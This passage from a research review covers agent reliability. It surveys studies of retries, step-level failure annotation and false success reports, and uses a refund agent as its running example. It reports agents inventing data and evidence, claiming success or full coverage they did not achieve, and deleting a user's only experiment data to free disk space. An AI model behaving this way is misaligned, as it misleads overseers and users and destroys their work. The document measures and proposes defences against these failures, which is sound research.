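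*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an agent is restored from a checkpoint, using a simulated bank that recognised repeated transfers by their reference number. In all 10 restored runs, the agent wrote a new reference number, so the bank made the transfer twice. No transfer was duplicated in the 10 runs without a restore. Ten runs with one model are too few to estimate a general rate, especially since the checkpoint was placed just before the transfer. But the paper also surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found reports of problems for all of them, such as repeated tool calls or changes left behind after a rewind.

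The shop could avoid both problems by having the harness, not the model, create one key for each approved refund. If the harness stores the key outside the checkpoint, a restored agent will reuse it, even if it writes a different reason for the refund.

### How the error reaches the model

Even when an agent knows a retry is safe, the way the harness presents the error affects whether it makes one. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The right response was to repeat the call after a temporary error, correct the call after an error that named a bad value, and stop when access was denied.

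Most harnesses leave a temporary error in the tool's reply. When the harness did this in the first study, five of the six models retried the call in at most 37% of cases. Restating the error in a separate note improved the choice of next action for five of the six models, and so did adding a sentence on what to do.

The best arrangement depended on the model. When the harness removed the failed call from the conversation and put the note in an earlier user message, Llama 3.3 70B stopped after only 2% of the errors it couldn't fix, compared with 95% when the harness changed nothing. When the harness kept the failed call and added the note as a new user message, the model stopped after all of them. For models outside the Llama family, the two versions performed about equally well on average. The kind of message affected what the agent did next, much as it mattered for the relabelled claims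 in *The Self-Correction Illusion*.

Woo and colleagues then built the new-message version into the software that runs the model. On ToolMaze, success after visible errors rose by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. The software had to infer the type of error from its wording and gave the right advice for only 29.8% of the errors, so better detection might increase the gain. The change had no measurable effect on another benchmark, which scored the final state after a long exchange.

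In a small test with a coding agent, a data service refused access. With the added message, the agent reported the refusal in all 12 runs. Without it, the agent reported the refusal in 7 of 12 runs, and in 5 it wrote a results file with invented data. But the message for temporary errors said that repeating the call should succeed, which would be bad advice after a payment timed out. Woo and colleagues recommend using that message only for calls that are safe to repeat.

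### Agents that repeat the failed call

Very small models have the opposite problem and repeat calls that they should change. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) gave six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters a choice among four possible calls. The models gave the failed call a probability of 0.06 before that call and its error message appeared in the conversation, and 0.54 afterwards.

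To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that didn't say whether the call had worked. The change in the log-probability of repeating the call then splits into two parts:

total change = effect of seeing the call + effect of learning that it failed

Seeing the failed call accounted for 83% of the total effect. The models were mostly copying text from their context, so a clearer error message or an instruction not to repeat failed calls made little difference. Replacing the failed call with a short description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect.

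Deleting the failed attempt made exact repetition 2.6 times as common as in the standard set-up. These models always chose their most likely next words instead of sampling, so an identical context led to an identical call. Gumaan found weaker copying in the larger of the models but warns against predicting the size at which copying would disappear.

Larger models also get stuck, though perhaps for other reasons. *SciAgentGym* (Shen, Yang et al., 2026) recorded 6,617 errors as agents worked on scientific problems with specialised tools. The errors arose naturally, so different models faced different ones. The median model responded to 32.9% of its errors. The rate of adjusting a call's parameters was only 6.6%, the rate of successfully switching to another approach was 15.3%, and loop escape (one minus the rate of identical repetition) was 35.7%.

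Recovery also varied during a run. Claude Sonnet 4 took a correct action immediately after 57% of its mistakes at steps six and seven, 9% at steps eight and nine, and 63% at steps ten to twelve. Qwen3-VL-8B's recovery rate fell from 29% to 10% and stayed low. The three-state model uses a single recovery rate, which would fit neither agent.

Reflection didn't help agents recover from faults in Gupta's *ReliabilityBench* (2026), which compared a plain ReAct agent with a Reflexion agent on 20 tasks such as booking flights. ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults (80.9%) and Reflexion from 35 of 52 (67.3%). Faults lowered ReAct's overall reliability by 7.5% and Reflexion's by 10.0%. Reflexion also made more extra tool calls per fault (1.8, compared with 1.2 for ReAct). The difference in recovery could be chance, and the models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, are old. Still, the result is plausible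 for transient faults, where repeating the call is often enough and writing an analysis gives the agent more chances to go wrong.

Gupta also tested faults separately. Agents completed 98.75% of runs with only timeouts and 93.75% with only rate limits, a difference of four runs in 80. Some agents gave up at a rate limit when they only needed to wait. A harness can do that waiting for them, but automatic retries are risky for actions with side effects. In Li's experiment, agents performed every action exactly once in 72% of runs, but in only 50% when the harness silently retried timeouts and server errors.

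## Studies that annotate whole runs step by step

In annotation studies, people or models read the whole record of a run, label each step right or wrong, mark the first mistake and follow what the agent does next. This helps researchers find where a failure in an ordinary run began, which they already know in a fault-injection experiment because they introduced the fault themselves.

Suppose the refund agent opens the wrong customer's order at step 3, calculates a refund from it at step 5 and pays it at step 8. The harm appears in the payment, but an annotator would mark step 3 as the error. Steps 5 and 8 are harder to label, because the agent's arithmetic was right and it paid the amount it had calculated. The results of these studies therefore depend heavily on the labelling rules.

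### How annotators choose the first mistake

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,518 runs. There were 565 software repairs from the SWE-bench family, 102 biological data analyses, and 1,851 runs from Terminal-Bench, where an agent works at a Linux command line. The paper calls the Terminal-Bench runs "computer use". The TRAVERSE benchmark contains 1,423 of the 2,518 runs with their labels.

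The annotators counted a step as a mistake if the agent committed to a thought or action instead of just reading something, the step was wrong on the evidence available at the time, and it led the task in the wrong direction. Two annotators looked for the first mistake in every run. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on which step was the first.

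The second condition is hard to apply. Many of the labels come from older collections, including the one in *CodeTracer* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026). Annotators for that collection had the reference solution, worked backwards from the failing test, and labelled ambiguous steps as incorrect. Rahman and colleagues checked and standardised these labels, but someone who knows how a run ended may still see a mistake in a step that was reasonable when the agent took it.

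Annotators agree less on very long runs. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LongRCA Bench*, collected 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps. When two people labelled the same run, they chose the same step 40.3% of the time and were more than 20 steps apart 38.1% of the time. Length may not be the only reason, because these annotators were looking for the earliest decisive error that the agent never repaired, which may be harder to identify than a first mistake.

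### What agents did after a first mistake

Annotators found a first mistake in 1,122 of the 2,518 runs. The agent still solved the task in 343 of them, or 30.5%. In 38.5% it never acknowledged the mistake, according to a language model that read its later reasoning. Agents that did notice had usually just received an error message. They caught the mistake without an error message in only about one run in seven.

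The results differed by type of work. Software agents failed to notice 76% of their first mistakes, yet they solved 72% of the runs that contained one. Computer-use agents usually noticed theirs but solved only 19% of such runs. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to the environment. In software work, tests expose errors and confirm repairs, whereas a command line often gives no such confirmation.

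That explanation is plausible, but the tasks also differed in difficulty. The published shares imply that agents solved about 75% of all the software runs and 37% of all the computer-use runs. Software runs with a marked mistake therefore succeeded almost as often as software runs overall. Tests may have caught the mistakes, or many of the mistakes may have been minor. Running the same tasks with and without the tests would help separate these explanations. Rahman and colleagues call the recovery figures and the contrast between domains directional.

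Noticing a mistake made little difference to whether agents succeeded. Software agents solved 76% of the runs whether or not they had noticed, and computer-use agents solved 18% when they had and 16% when they hadn't. If the two kinds of work were pooled, noticing would look harmful, because agents noticed most often in computer use, where they rarely recovered anyway. This fits DMAIC-Bench, where agents often reported a failed check correctly and then carried on.

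The kind of mistake also changed over the run. Faulty reasoning and planning made up 46% of first mistakes but 35% of all mistakes. Faulty actions, such as invalid or repeated commands, made up 24% of first mistakes and 45% of all mistakes. A language model assigned these categories, and its labels agreed only moderately with a second model's, so small differences between categories mean little. But the pattern suggests that many failed commands result from earlier faulty reasoning or planning, which repeating the command can't correct.

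### How errors spread from step to step

Rahman and colleagues also used the step labels to test whether mistakes are independent, as the p^N model assumes. They compared steps that followed a right step with steps that followed a wrong one.

| Previous step | Next step wrong, software | Next step wrong, computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Wrong | 40.4% | 58.1% |

A wrong step was 13.7 times as likely after another wrong step in software work, and 10.9 times as likely in computer use. If mistakes were independent, the two rows would be the same.

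Rahman and colleagues conclude that one error makes the next more likely. The ratios alone don't prove this, because runs differ in difficulty. Suppose nine runs in ten have a 1% chance of a mistake at every step, the tenth has a 40% chance, and no mistake affects another. Across all runs, 33% of the steps that follow a wrong step would be wrong, compared with 3.5% of those that follow a right step, because most wrong steps come from the difficult runs. The labelling rules could add to the effect if annotators mark both a bad plan and the steps that carry it out as wrong.

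Experiments give better evidence that errors spread to later steps. Sinha and colleagues, for example, planted errors in a model's history and saw its later accuracy fall. The annotated runs are consistent with this. A language model classified 58% of the mistakes in the first third of a run as new, rather than as consequences of earlier ones, compared with 39% in the last third.

An agent that goes back to taking correct steps hasn't necessarily recovered. At the rates in the table, a series of wrong steps lasts an average of 1.7 steps in software work and 2.4 in computer use. After that, the agent may take sensible steps but still rely on the wrong order number. In about 84% of failed software and computer-use runs, annotators labelled the last step correct. A shop that reviewed only the end of each run would miss most of these failures.

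### How long a mistake can still be repaired

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, looked more closely at timing. They studied 1,794 runs on 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, using three harnesses and seven models, mostly from 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people reviewed each failed run and decided the final labels. Agreement between reviewers ranged from 0.78 to 0.94.

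Annotators marked three points in each of the 1,184 failed runs: the decisive error (median step 7), the point after which the agent never made a correct repair (median step 12), and the first visible sign of trouble (median step 16). These runs had a median length of 27 steps.

One agent had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository failed without printing an error, so the agent assumed it had worked. By step 6, it was building the site in the wrong directory. The first error message appeared at step 23, when the agent tried to save the finished work.

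The median time for repair, from the decisive error to the point of no return, was one step. This is less than the five steps between the two medians, 7 and 12, because the difference between two medians is not necessarily the median difference. In 39% of failed runs the agent had no steps in which to repair the error, while in 20% it had more than ten. These figures can understate how long repair was possible, because they are based on what the agents did. If an agent could have repaired a mistake at step 20 but never tried, the annotators would still have placed the point of no return earlier.

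Only 18% of failed runs stopped soon after that point. Zhao and colleagues classified the other runs by what the agent mostly did in its remaining steps, all of which they counted as wasted.

| What the agent did next | Share of failed runs | Share of wasted steps | Median steps remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave up | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Tried to repair the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Repeated the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
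| Ran checks that couldn't change the result | 28% | 15% | 9 |

In the remaining 15%, the agent claimed success based on invented evidence. Repeating the same approach and repairing the wrong problem together accounted for 68% of the wasted steps, so most of the waste came from the loops that are supposed to correct a failing run. An agent that misdiagnoses a fault can make one reasonable repair after another without fixing the cause.

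A larger step limit doesn't help much in such cases. Li and colleagues found that raising the limit from 40 steps to 100 lifted Claude Sonnet 4's success rate from 38% to about 42% and left GPT-5's at 47%.

Agents met visible error signals about equally often in successful and failed runs (74% and 72%), but responded to at least one in 92% of the successful runs and 37% of the failed ones. Successful repairs took a median of 5 steps, compared with 12 for failed attempts. Some of the gap between 92% and 37% comes from how responses were counted, so the gap alone doesn't show that agents succeed by responding to errors. The count for failed runs includes only responses before the point of no return, and in many of these runs the first signal came later.

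Zhao and colleagues also tested whether a monitor could catch failures as they happened. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given the beginning of a run, but not its outcome, and judged whether the agent had already passed the point of no return. It caught 18.2% of the cases where the agent had done so when given only the task's name, and 28.8% when also given the main requirements. Its alarms were correct 82% of the time, but it flagged fewer than 9% of failures before the point of no return. The refund agent's monitor would likewise need the refund policy, because without it a payment that breaks the policy may look normal.

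### Evidence that agents had and did not use

Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed multi-agent runs to see what information was available before each failure. In 68 runs (72%), the record contained something that contradicted the error. Agents failed to act on it in 60 of these runs (88%). In 41 of the 60, no agent mentioned the evidence, and in the other 19 an agent acknowledged it but continued as before. One agent assigned to verify distances to some gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

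None of the agents' responses, such as retries and new plans, fully removed the faulty state, though four removed part of it. The method almost guarantees this result, so it is not strong evidence against retrying. The annotator recorded the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure. If a response had fully removed a fault, its consequences would not have reached the failure, and the annotator would have recorded a different fault.

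Wang and colleagues also annotated no successful runs, so their figures, including the 72%, can't show whether unused evidence is more common in failures. Successful runs may contain ignored warnings too, and a reader who knows that a run failed can search for contradicting evidence.

Claude did all the annotation, and the study doesn't measure how often it agreed with people who used the same rules. For 88 of the runs, there was already a human label for the step whose correction would have avoided the failure, so Wang and colleagues could compare Claude's choice with it. Claude chose the same step in 40 runs, an earlier step in 37, often because a plan already contained the wrong assumption, and a later step in 11.

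A text search, which doesn't depend on an annotator's judgment, showed that 26 of 58 runs from one of the systems had crashed when the model provider's content filter blocked a request from the coordinating agent. In 25 of them, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Human annotators blamed a different agent for 21 of these 25 failures. An annotator who assumes that every failure starts with an agent can easily miss a fault in the harness.

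Wang and colleagues also judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In most of the others, the plan, the task description or the stopping rule was faulty, and a restored agent would have followed it again.

### Why the recovery figures disagree

The studies report that agents recovered from mistakes 30.5% of the time, 71% of the time, or never, but the two percentages have different denominators. Zhao and colleagues found that in 71% of *successful* runs, the agent had made at least one error and overcome it. The 30.5% is the share of runs *with a mistake* that the agent went on to solve. The table gives both rates for each study. The figures for Zhao and colleagues' runs with an error are approximate, because the number of such runs is estimated as 71% of the 610 successes plus all 1,184 failures.

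| Runs in the denominator | Study | Solved despite a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with an identifiable first mistake | Rahman and colleagues | 343 of 1,122 (30.5%) |
| All runs with an error | Zhao and colleagues | about 433 of 1,617 (27%) |
| Successful runs | Rahman and colleagues | 343 of 1,151 (30%) |
| Successful runs | Zhao and colleagues | about 433 of 610 (71%) |
| Failed runs only | Wang and colleagues | 0 of 95, by design |

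On the first basis, the two large studies nearly agree, but partly by coincidence. Zhao and colleagues assigned a decisive error to every failed run. Rahman and colleagues found no single first mistake in another 588 of their failed runs and excluded them from the 30.5% figure. Counting those runs as failures to recover lowers the figure to 20%.

The gap remains on the second basis, even for similar tasks. Annotators found a mistake in 23% of the successful computer-use runs in one study and in 71% of the successful runs in the study by Zhao and colleagues. Both studies used Terminal-Bench and took many runs from the CodeTracer collection, so the most likely reason for the gap is that Zhao and colleagues counted smaller errors. Counting every mistyped command leads to many recorded recoveries, because mistyped commands are easy to fix.

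The shop therefore can't take the recovery rate r in the three-state model from any of these studies. It would have to decide which mistakes matter, check both successful and failed runs for them, and calculate what fraction of the runs with such a mistake were solved. Agents newer than those from 2025 may also do better.

### Harmful actions in runs that passed

A run can pass its test and still do harm. In one example from Rahman and colleagues, an agent was building a project when the disk filled up. It deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long experiment, and then finished the build. The test checked only the build, so the run counted as solved.

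Rahman and colleagues searched all 2,518 runs for unsafe actions and had language models judge the candidates. One judge flagged 65 actions as unsafe, most of which overwrote files, deleted data or destroyed databases. None was necessary for the task, 75% were irreversible, and in 97% the agent had not acknowledged any risk.

Between 3 and 14 of the 1,151 solved runs (roughly 0.3% to 1.2%) contained an irreversible, destructive action, depending on the judge. The range is wide because such actions are rare and difficult to judge. Agents may also delete things more or less often in a test environment than in a real one. But for a shop with 100,000 refunds a year, even the lower rate would mean about 300 damaging runs counted as successes.

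Annotators had marked 54% of these actions as correct, so the ordinary step labels would have missed most of them. The labels record whether a step helps with the task, and deleting someone's data to free disk space can help. A keyword search would have missed 77% of the actions. An audit for side effects therefore needs a separate question, such as whether the agent changed anything it didn't need to change.

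### Whether models can find the mistake

People can't read every run of a busy agent, so developers would like models to do it. Rahman and colleagues gave six models the runs in TRAVERSE and asked them to find the first mistake. In software runs with a mistake, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, named the exact step 26.8% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so 7.2% of the time. In computer-use runs, GPT-5.5 did best, at 32.3%. Many answers were close to the right step, with GPT-5.5 coming within three steps in 48.7% of the software runs.

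The models seemed better at judging whether a run contained a mistake at all, but the best scores were only slightly above what flagging every run would have achieved. The usual score, F1, combines the share of flagged runs that are faulty with the share of faulty runs caught. GPT-5.5 had the best F1 on software runs, 69.9%. Because 306 of the 600 runs were faulty, flagging every run would have scored 67.5%. In computer use, the best model scored 88.2%, and flagging every run would have scored 85.7%.

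Newer methods do better on short runs. *DeFA* (2026) traces dependencies between steps and identifies the exact step in 52.7% of runs on Who&When, a set of failed multi-agent runs that Wang and colleagues also used. On the longest runs, with 33 to 130 steps, it does so in only 17.2%. The best method that Zhang and colleagues tested on their full set found the human-labelled step in 24.1% of runs. People often disagreed about that step, so some of these errors may be reasonable alternative answers.

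Rahman and colleagues also trained Scout, a small model with 4 billion parameters, to label each step. They first gave it worked examples, then rewarded labels that matched the human ones. Most steps are correct, so the reward had to discourage Scout from labeling every step correct. For faulty runs, the main part of the reward therefore multiplied its accuracy on correct steps by its accuracy on wrong ones. Labeling every step correct scores 0 this way, whereas averaging the two accuracies would give 0.5.

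Rahman and colleagues report that Scout located mistakes better than the much larger models. They then had an agent attempt each task several times. Scout estimated the probability that each attempt was correct, and the harness kept the one with the highest estimate.

| Benchmark | One attempt | Selected by Scout | Selected by Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 81.8% | 90.2% | 84.3% |
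| SWE-bench Verified | 75.6% | 78.0% | 75.8% |

The gain on Terminal-Bench is seven or eight tasks out of 89. Most of Scout's training runs came from Terminal-Bench, which may explain why it did best there. The one-attempt figures are for Claude Opus 4.6. On SWE-bench Verified, another agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash, reached 76.8% in one attempt, so Scout's advantage over it is small. On the biological data analyses, which were not in Scout's training data, selection raised success from 50.1% to 53.2%.

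This kind of selection suits work an agent can do several times without consequences, such as writing a patch. A refund agent can't pay five refunds and keep the best one, but it could draft five and pay the one the checker ranks highest, provided that drafting doesn't change the shop's records.

### Whether the marked step caused the failure

An annotator can say that a step was wrong and that the run later failed. To call the step the cause, the annotator must also know what would have happened without it. The agent might have failed anyway, or it might still have had a good chance of recovering until much later in the run. The record contains only what did happen, so reading it more carefully can't establish whether the step caused the failure.

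Rerunning the agent can. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, took 47 failed software runs by an agent using Qwen3.6-27B. They rebuilt the state of the environment at many points in each run and let the agent continue from there, at least eight times per point. The share of continuations that succeeded estimates V(h_t), the agent's chance of success after step t. The loss at that step is

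Δ_t = V(h_{t−1}) − V(h_t)

Over a failed run, the drops in the chance of success add up to the agent's usual success rate on the task. If that rate is 50% and the chance falls from 50% to 10% at step 6, that step accounts for four fifths of the total loss.

Shen and colleagues then gave the runs to four OpenAI models with TRAVERSE's instructions for finding the first mistake. The models returned 188 answers, of which 26 were "no mistake" and 162 named a step. Of the steps named, 107 (66%) caused no measurable fall in the chance of success. Only 7 of the 188 answers named the step with the largest fall. The newest two models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, also reported a mistake in eight of ten successful runs. One human annotator flagged only one of those ten runs, but five of the ten labels tested for that annotator also marked steps that caused no measurable fall.

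These results cast doubt on the idea that most failures have a single turning point. In 30 of the 47 runs, the chance of success declined over several steps, and no single step accounted for half the loss. In simulations, the method picked the same decisive step only 28% of the time, even with hundreds of continuations per run. The results don't directly test TRAVERSE's human labels, which cover other runs, and one annotator is a tiny sample.

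In one run with a clear turning point, the agent searched for a file at step 6 and settled on the wrong part of the program. Of the 32 continuations started before that step, 9 succeeded, and none of those started after it did. The search itself was harmless, and a reader might not have marked anything until the agent edited the wrong code.

The difference matters for retrying, because a harness must decide when to abandon a run. Shen and colleagues estimated the effect of restarting at different points, allowing each restart only the steps that remained. Restarting where the measurements showed a benefit raised expected success from 44% to 57%. When the harness restarted at the step a model had marked, expected success fell by 3 to 8 percentage points, partly because the models also interrupted runs that were going well. The 57% estimate assumes that the harness never interrupts a run that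 would have succeeded, and the measurements required an average of 331 continuations per run, too many for live use. In a test with real restarts, 39% succeeded, compared with 26% when the agent continued from the same point.

Other methods change a step before rerunning what follows. *CausalFlow* (2026) attributes the failure to a step if at least one of several corrected versions of that step turns failure into success. Because agents' outputs are partly random, a fair test should also rerun the original step, which might succeed by luck. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, compares the whole range of outcomes with and without the change, and warns that the step that issues a wrong refund is usually not the step where the agent decided to issue it.

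The shop could do this on a small scale in a copy of its systems. It might take the run in which the agent opened the wrong customer's order and restart it from just after step 3, ten times with the wrong order and ten times with the right one. If the agent pays the right refund in two of the ten runs with the wrong order and nine of the ten with the right one, the wrong order very probably caused the failure. If it succeeds in two of ten either way, something else caused the failure, and a check on order numbers would not have prevented it.

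## Studies that compare agents' reports with what they did

A false success is a run in which the agent says the task is done but the state of the system shows it is not, as when a refund agent tells a customer that the money is on its way and the shop's ledger shows no payment. A crash or a handover to a person alerts someone to the problem, but a false success looks like a completed refund until the customer complains.

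To measure false success, researchers compare the agent's closing claim with the final state of the database or files. A program can usually check the final state, but the claim is harder to classify because agents word their last messages in many ways.

### How often agents claim success after failing

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examines 9,876 runs by eight model families from the public leaderboard of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a phone company. Advani sorted the 1,730 failed runs by searching each run's last message for set phrases. "Your refund has been processed" counted as a claim of success, and "I cannot" or a transfer to a human counted as an honest failure. Messages with both kinds of phrase, or neither, were classed as ambiguous.

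| Domain | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 of 1,797 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Shop | 895 of 4,029 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 442 of 4,050 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

The percentages are shares of failed runs. About 10% of all airline and shop runs ended in a false success. If the agents also claimed success in every run that succeeded, 11% to 12% of their claims of success were false.

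A phrase search can't check each claim an agent makes. If an agent cancelled one order, forgot another, and truthfully reported cancelling the first, the search would still label the run a false success. But a person who read 100 of the runs with that label agreed with it in 92 of them.

The rate also varied by model, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model reasons at length before it answers, but its reasoning tended to consist of arguments that the action should have worked, rather than checks of whether it had.

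In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can inspect and change the state, for example on their own phone. Agents may make fewer false claims when the customer can disprove them, but Advani treats this only as a hypothesis. The evidence comes from one domain with 15 false successes, and fixing a phone differs from refunding an order in many other ways. The phrase search may also miss claims such as "your connection should work now". A better test would run the same tasks with and without giving the customer this access.

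In AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps for email, shopping and payments, agents record "success" or "fail" in a database, so their reports don't have to be interpreted from their wording. Advani used the two agent designs that sometimes record a failure. Of their 1,879 failed runs with a verdict, 1,425 (75.8%) were recorded as "success". Another 1,042 runs stopped without a verdict, and counting those as failures would lower the share to about 49%. Either way, 71% of the 2,014 recorded successes were false. The models date from the GPT-4 era, so these rates are weak evidence about current ones.

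Newer agents still claim to have completed tasks they failed. In *RUIBench* (2026), which tests coding agents on robot tasks, Claude Code claimed completion at the end of 82.1% of its failed episodes, and Codex did so in 70.9% of its own.

### Why model judges missed false success

A shop might ask another model to read each run and decide whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five such judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on τ²-bench. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real success. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. No judge scored above 0.65 with any prompt, even one that listed the actions the agent should have taken.

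Confident wording seemed to make the judges less likely to identify failed runs. Their ratings of how likely a run was to have failed, on a scale from 0 to 1, were 0.27 to 0.36 points higher for failed runs with honest admissions than for failed runs with confident claims. When Advani had GPT-4o rewrite honest admissions as confident claims without changing the tool calls, the judges GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 each changed their verdict in 11 of 45 cases. But wording can't fully explain the judges' errors, because removing the closing message raised Sonnet's AUROC only from 0.58 to 0.64.

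Simple text classifiers did better than the judges at finding false successes. They count the words and word pairs in a run and learn from labelled examples which ones go with false success. On tasks not in the training data, their AUROC was about 0.83. A person who could review only a tenth of all runs would see 72% of the false successes if the classifier chose the runs, and 13% if the best judge chose them. About half of the runs the classifier flagged would be false alarms.

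The classifiers had an advantage, since they had learned from labelled runs in the same domains, while the judges had seen no examples. When Advani trained them on airline runs and tested them on shop runs, or the reverse, AUROC fell to 0.69 or less. Adding 100 labelled runs of each kind from the new domain raised one classifier's AUROC back to 0.83. The shop would therefore need to label some of its own runs first.

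On AppWorld, the comparison between the best classifier (0.95) and the best judge (0.54) is misleading because every run in it had failed. The classifier only predicted which verdict the agent had recorded. A perfect judge would have labeled every run incomplete and scored about 0.5.

### Reports after a failure the agent can see

Agents may sometimes report a false success because they overlooked an error. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) made the error hard to overlook. Each of its 100 tasks gave the model a request and the record of a tool that had failed, such as a crashed test runner, and the model only had to write the reply. With an ordinary prompt, six models claimed an unsupported success in 22.8% of replies.

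Two kinds of request produced most of these claims. In the first three models tested, which included Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, the rate was 85% when the request forced the model to choose an answer. The rate was also high when the user asked the model to conceal the failure, but near zero when the request was neutral, was urgent or mentioned an expected answer. The test used all five kinds equally often, so the overall rate would be much lower among customers who rarely force a choice. The tasks also differed between kinds, so the wording may not explain the whole difference.

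Developers can unintentionally build a harness that forces a choice. If the harness asks the refund agent whether the task is complete, yes or no, the agent cannot report that the payment tool failed and the outcome is unknown. Zhu and colleagues tried two remedies. Instructing agents to be open about failures lowered the rate of false success to 9.3%, although one model, Nemotron Super 3, still had a rate of 20.5%. Requiring a report with four fields (status, evidence, limitation and next action) lowered the overall rate to 0.8%.

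The share of useful replies also rose, from 74.9% with the ordinary prompt to 98.8% with the four fields, so the models were not simply refusing to help. Because a tool had failed in every task, the experiment can't show whether the four-field report would also lead models to report real successes as doubtful.

### Reports on coding work

Agents also misreport their work when all their tools function. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review collections of files, such as the code of a billing service. All the files fitted in the models' context, and a file counted as read if the agent had read a single distinctive line of it, but agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In these incomplete reviews, agents claimed full coverage 52.8% of the time, didn't mention the gap 27.5%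 of the time, and disclosed it 19.6% of the time.

Within the Claude and GPT families, more capable models that left files unread were no more likely to disclose it than less capable ones. Making agents delegate parts of the review to other agents increased coverage, but 83% to 100% of the reviews that remained incomplete, depending on the model, did not disclose that files were unread.

Agents that falsely claimed full coverage missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had read something from every file. Unread text explains most of the misses, since agents reported 83% of the defects whose evidence they had read and only 2% of the others. Agents that disclosed their incomplete coverage missed more defects (76.8%), but they had warned the user. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to demand thorough reading because simpler collections did not reliably lead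 agents to falsely claim full coverage. These rates therefore apply to demanding reviews and not to agent work in general.

The best figure for ordinary coding sessions comes from Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They compared 435 work reports from recorded sessions in public repositories with the records of the work itself, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37.2%). A wrong count of files is enough to make a report unfaithful, so this figure is not the rate at which agents falsely reported success. In a separate set of 339 claims, taken from cases where a user objected and the agent conceded, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved.

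False claims of success often accompanied real work. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". It had pushed to the wrong branch, so the pull request the user wanted updated had not changed. Another agent reported that a fix was running in production, but it had relied on a health check of the previous version. A refund agent could make the same kind of mistake by citing a genuine payment confirmation from a different order.

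Yang and colleagues also tested whether a current model, GPT-6 Astra, could catch unfaithful claims. When they simply asked it to find them, it caught 60%, and 79% of the claims it flagged were in fact unfaithful. They then had it pick out each claim and compare it with the records, using the kinds of error they had found earlier as a guide. With this method it caught 87%, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful.

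That is much better than Advani's judges did. But the model is newer, the work is different, and the detector checked single claims instead of judging whole runs, so we can't tell which of these changes explains the improvement.

### Successful results that hide a fault

An agent's report that "all tests pass" can be true and still give the wrong impression, because the program may be unsafe. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) used seven agent frameworks, all running GPT-4o-mini, to write or repair security-sensitive code. In 170 of 1,030 runs, the code passed its functional checks but had a security flaw that a reviewer confirmed.

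In 48.2% of these cases the agent had left out a necessary protection, in 30.6% it had introduced a new flaw, and in 21.2% it had added a protection that an attacker could get around. One task was to stop attackers from inserting their own commands into a program. The agent limited the length of the input and renamed some variables, but kept the unsafe call. The tests used only harmless inputs, so the code passed.

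Bai and colleagues chose tasks to cover many kinds of flaw, so 170 in 1,030 is not a general rate. The model is also old. Some of the frameworks divide the work among several agents, and in their three most common patterns, which covered 87 cases, a reviewing agent let the flaw through. This doesn't show how often reviewers fail, because the sample contains only flaws that survived to the end.

Customer-service runs can hide a different fault. In *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), Cao, Driouich and Thomas define a corrupt success as a run that reaches the right final state by breaking procedure. The refund agent might, for example, pay the right amount without checking the customer's identity. The researchers had GPT-5 judge runs on τ-bench by whether the agent:

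- followed the policy
- described the policy correctly
- reported data accurately
- did what it said it had done
- respected the customer's wishes
- answered the customer's questions

| Model and domain | Success | Success with all six conditions met | Share of successes that were corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, shop | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, shop | 61% | 27% | 56% |
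| Kimi K2 Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral Large 3, shop | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral Large 3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

On the shop tasks, Mistral did better than Kimi on the ordinary score but worse on the stricter one. Cao and colleagues checked all 131 corrupt successes in the airline tasks by hand and confirmed 94% to 95% of them, depending on the model.

All six conditions have equal weight, so a misquoted rule counts as much as an unauthorised payment, and the range of 27% to 78% does not show how many successes did harm. The models also broke different conditions. In the airline tasks, GPT-5's most common violations were breaches of policy (35%), while Kimi's were false statements about policy (48%).

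The benchmark passes runs that are corrupt successes and fails runs that are false successes. A check limited to the final records would catch only the false successes.

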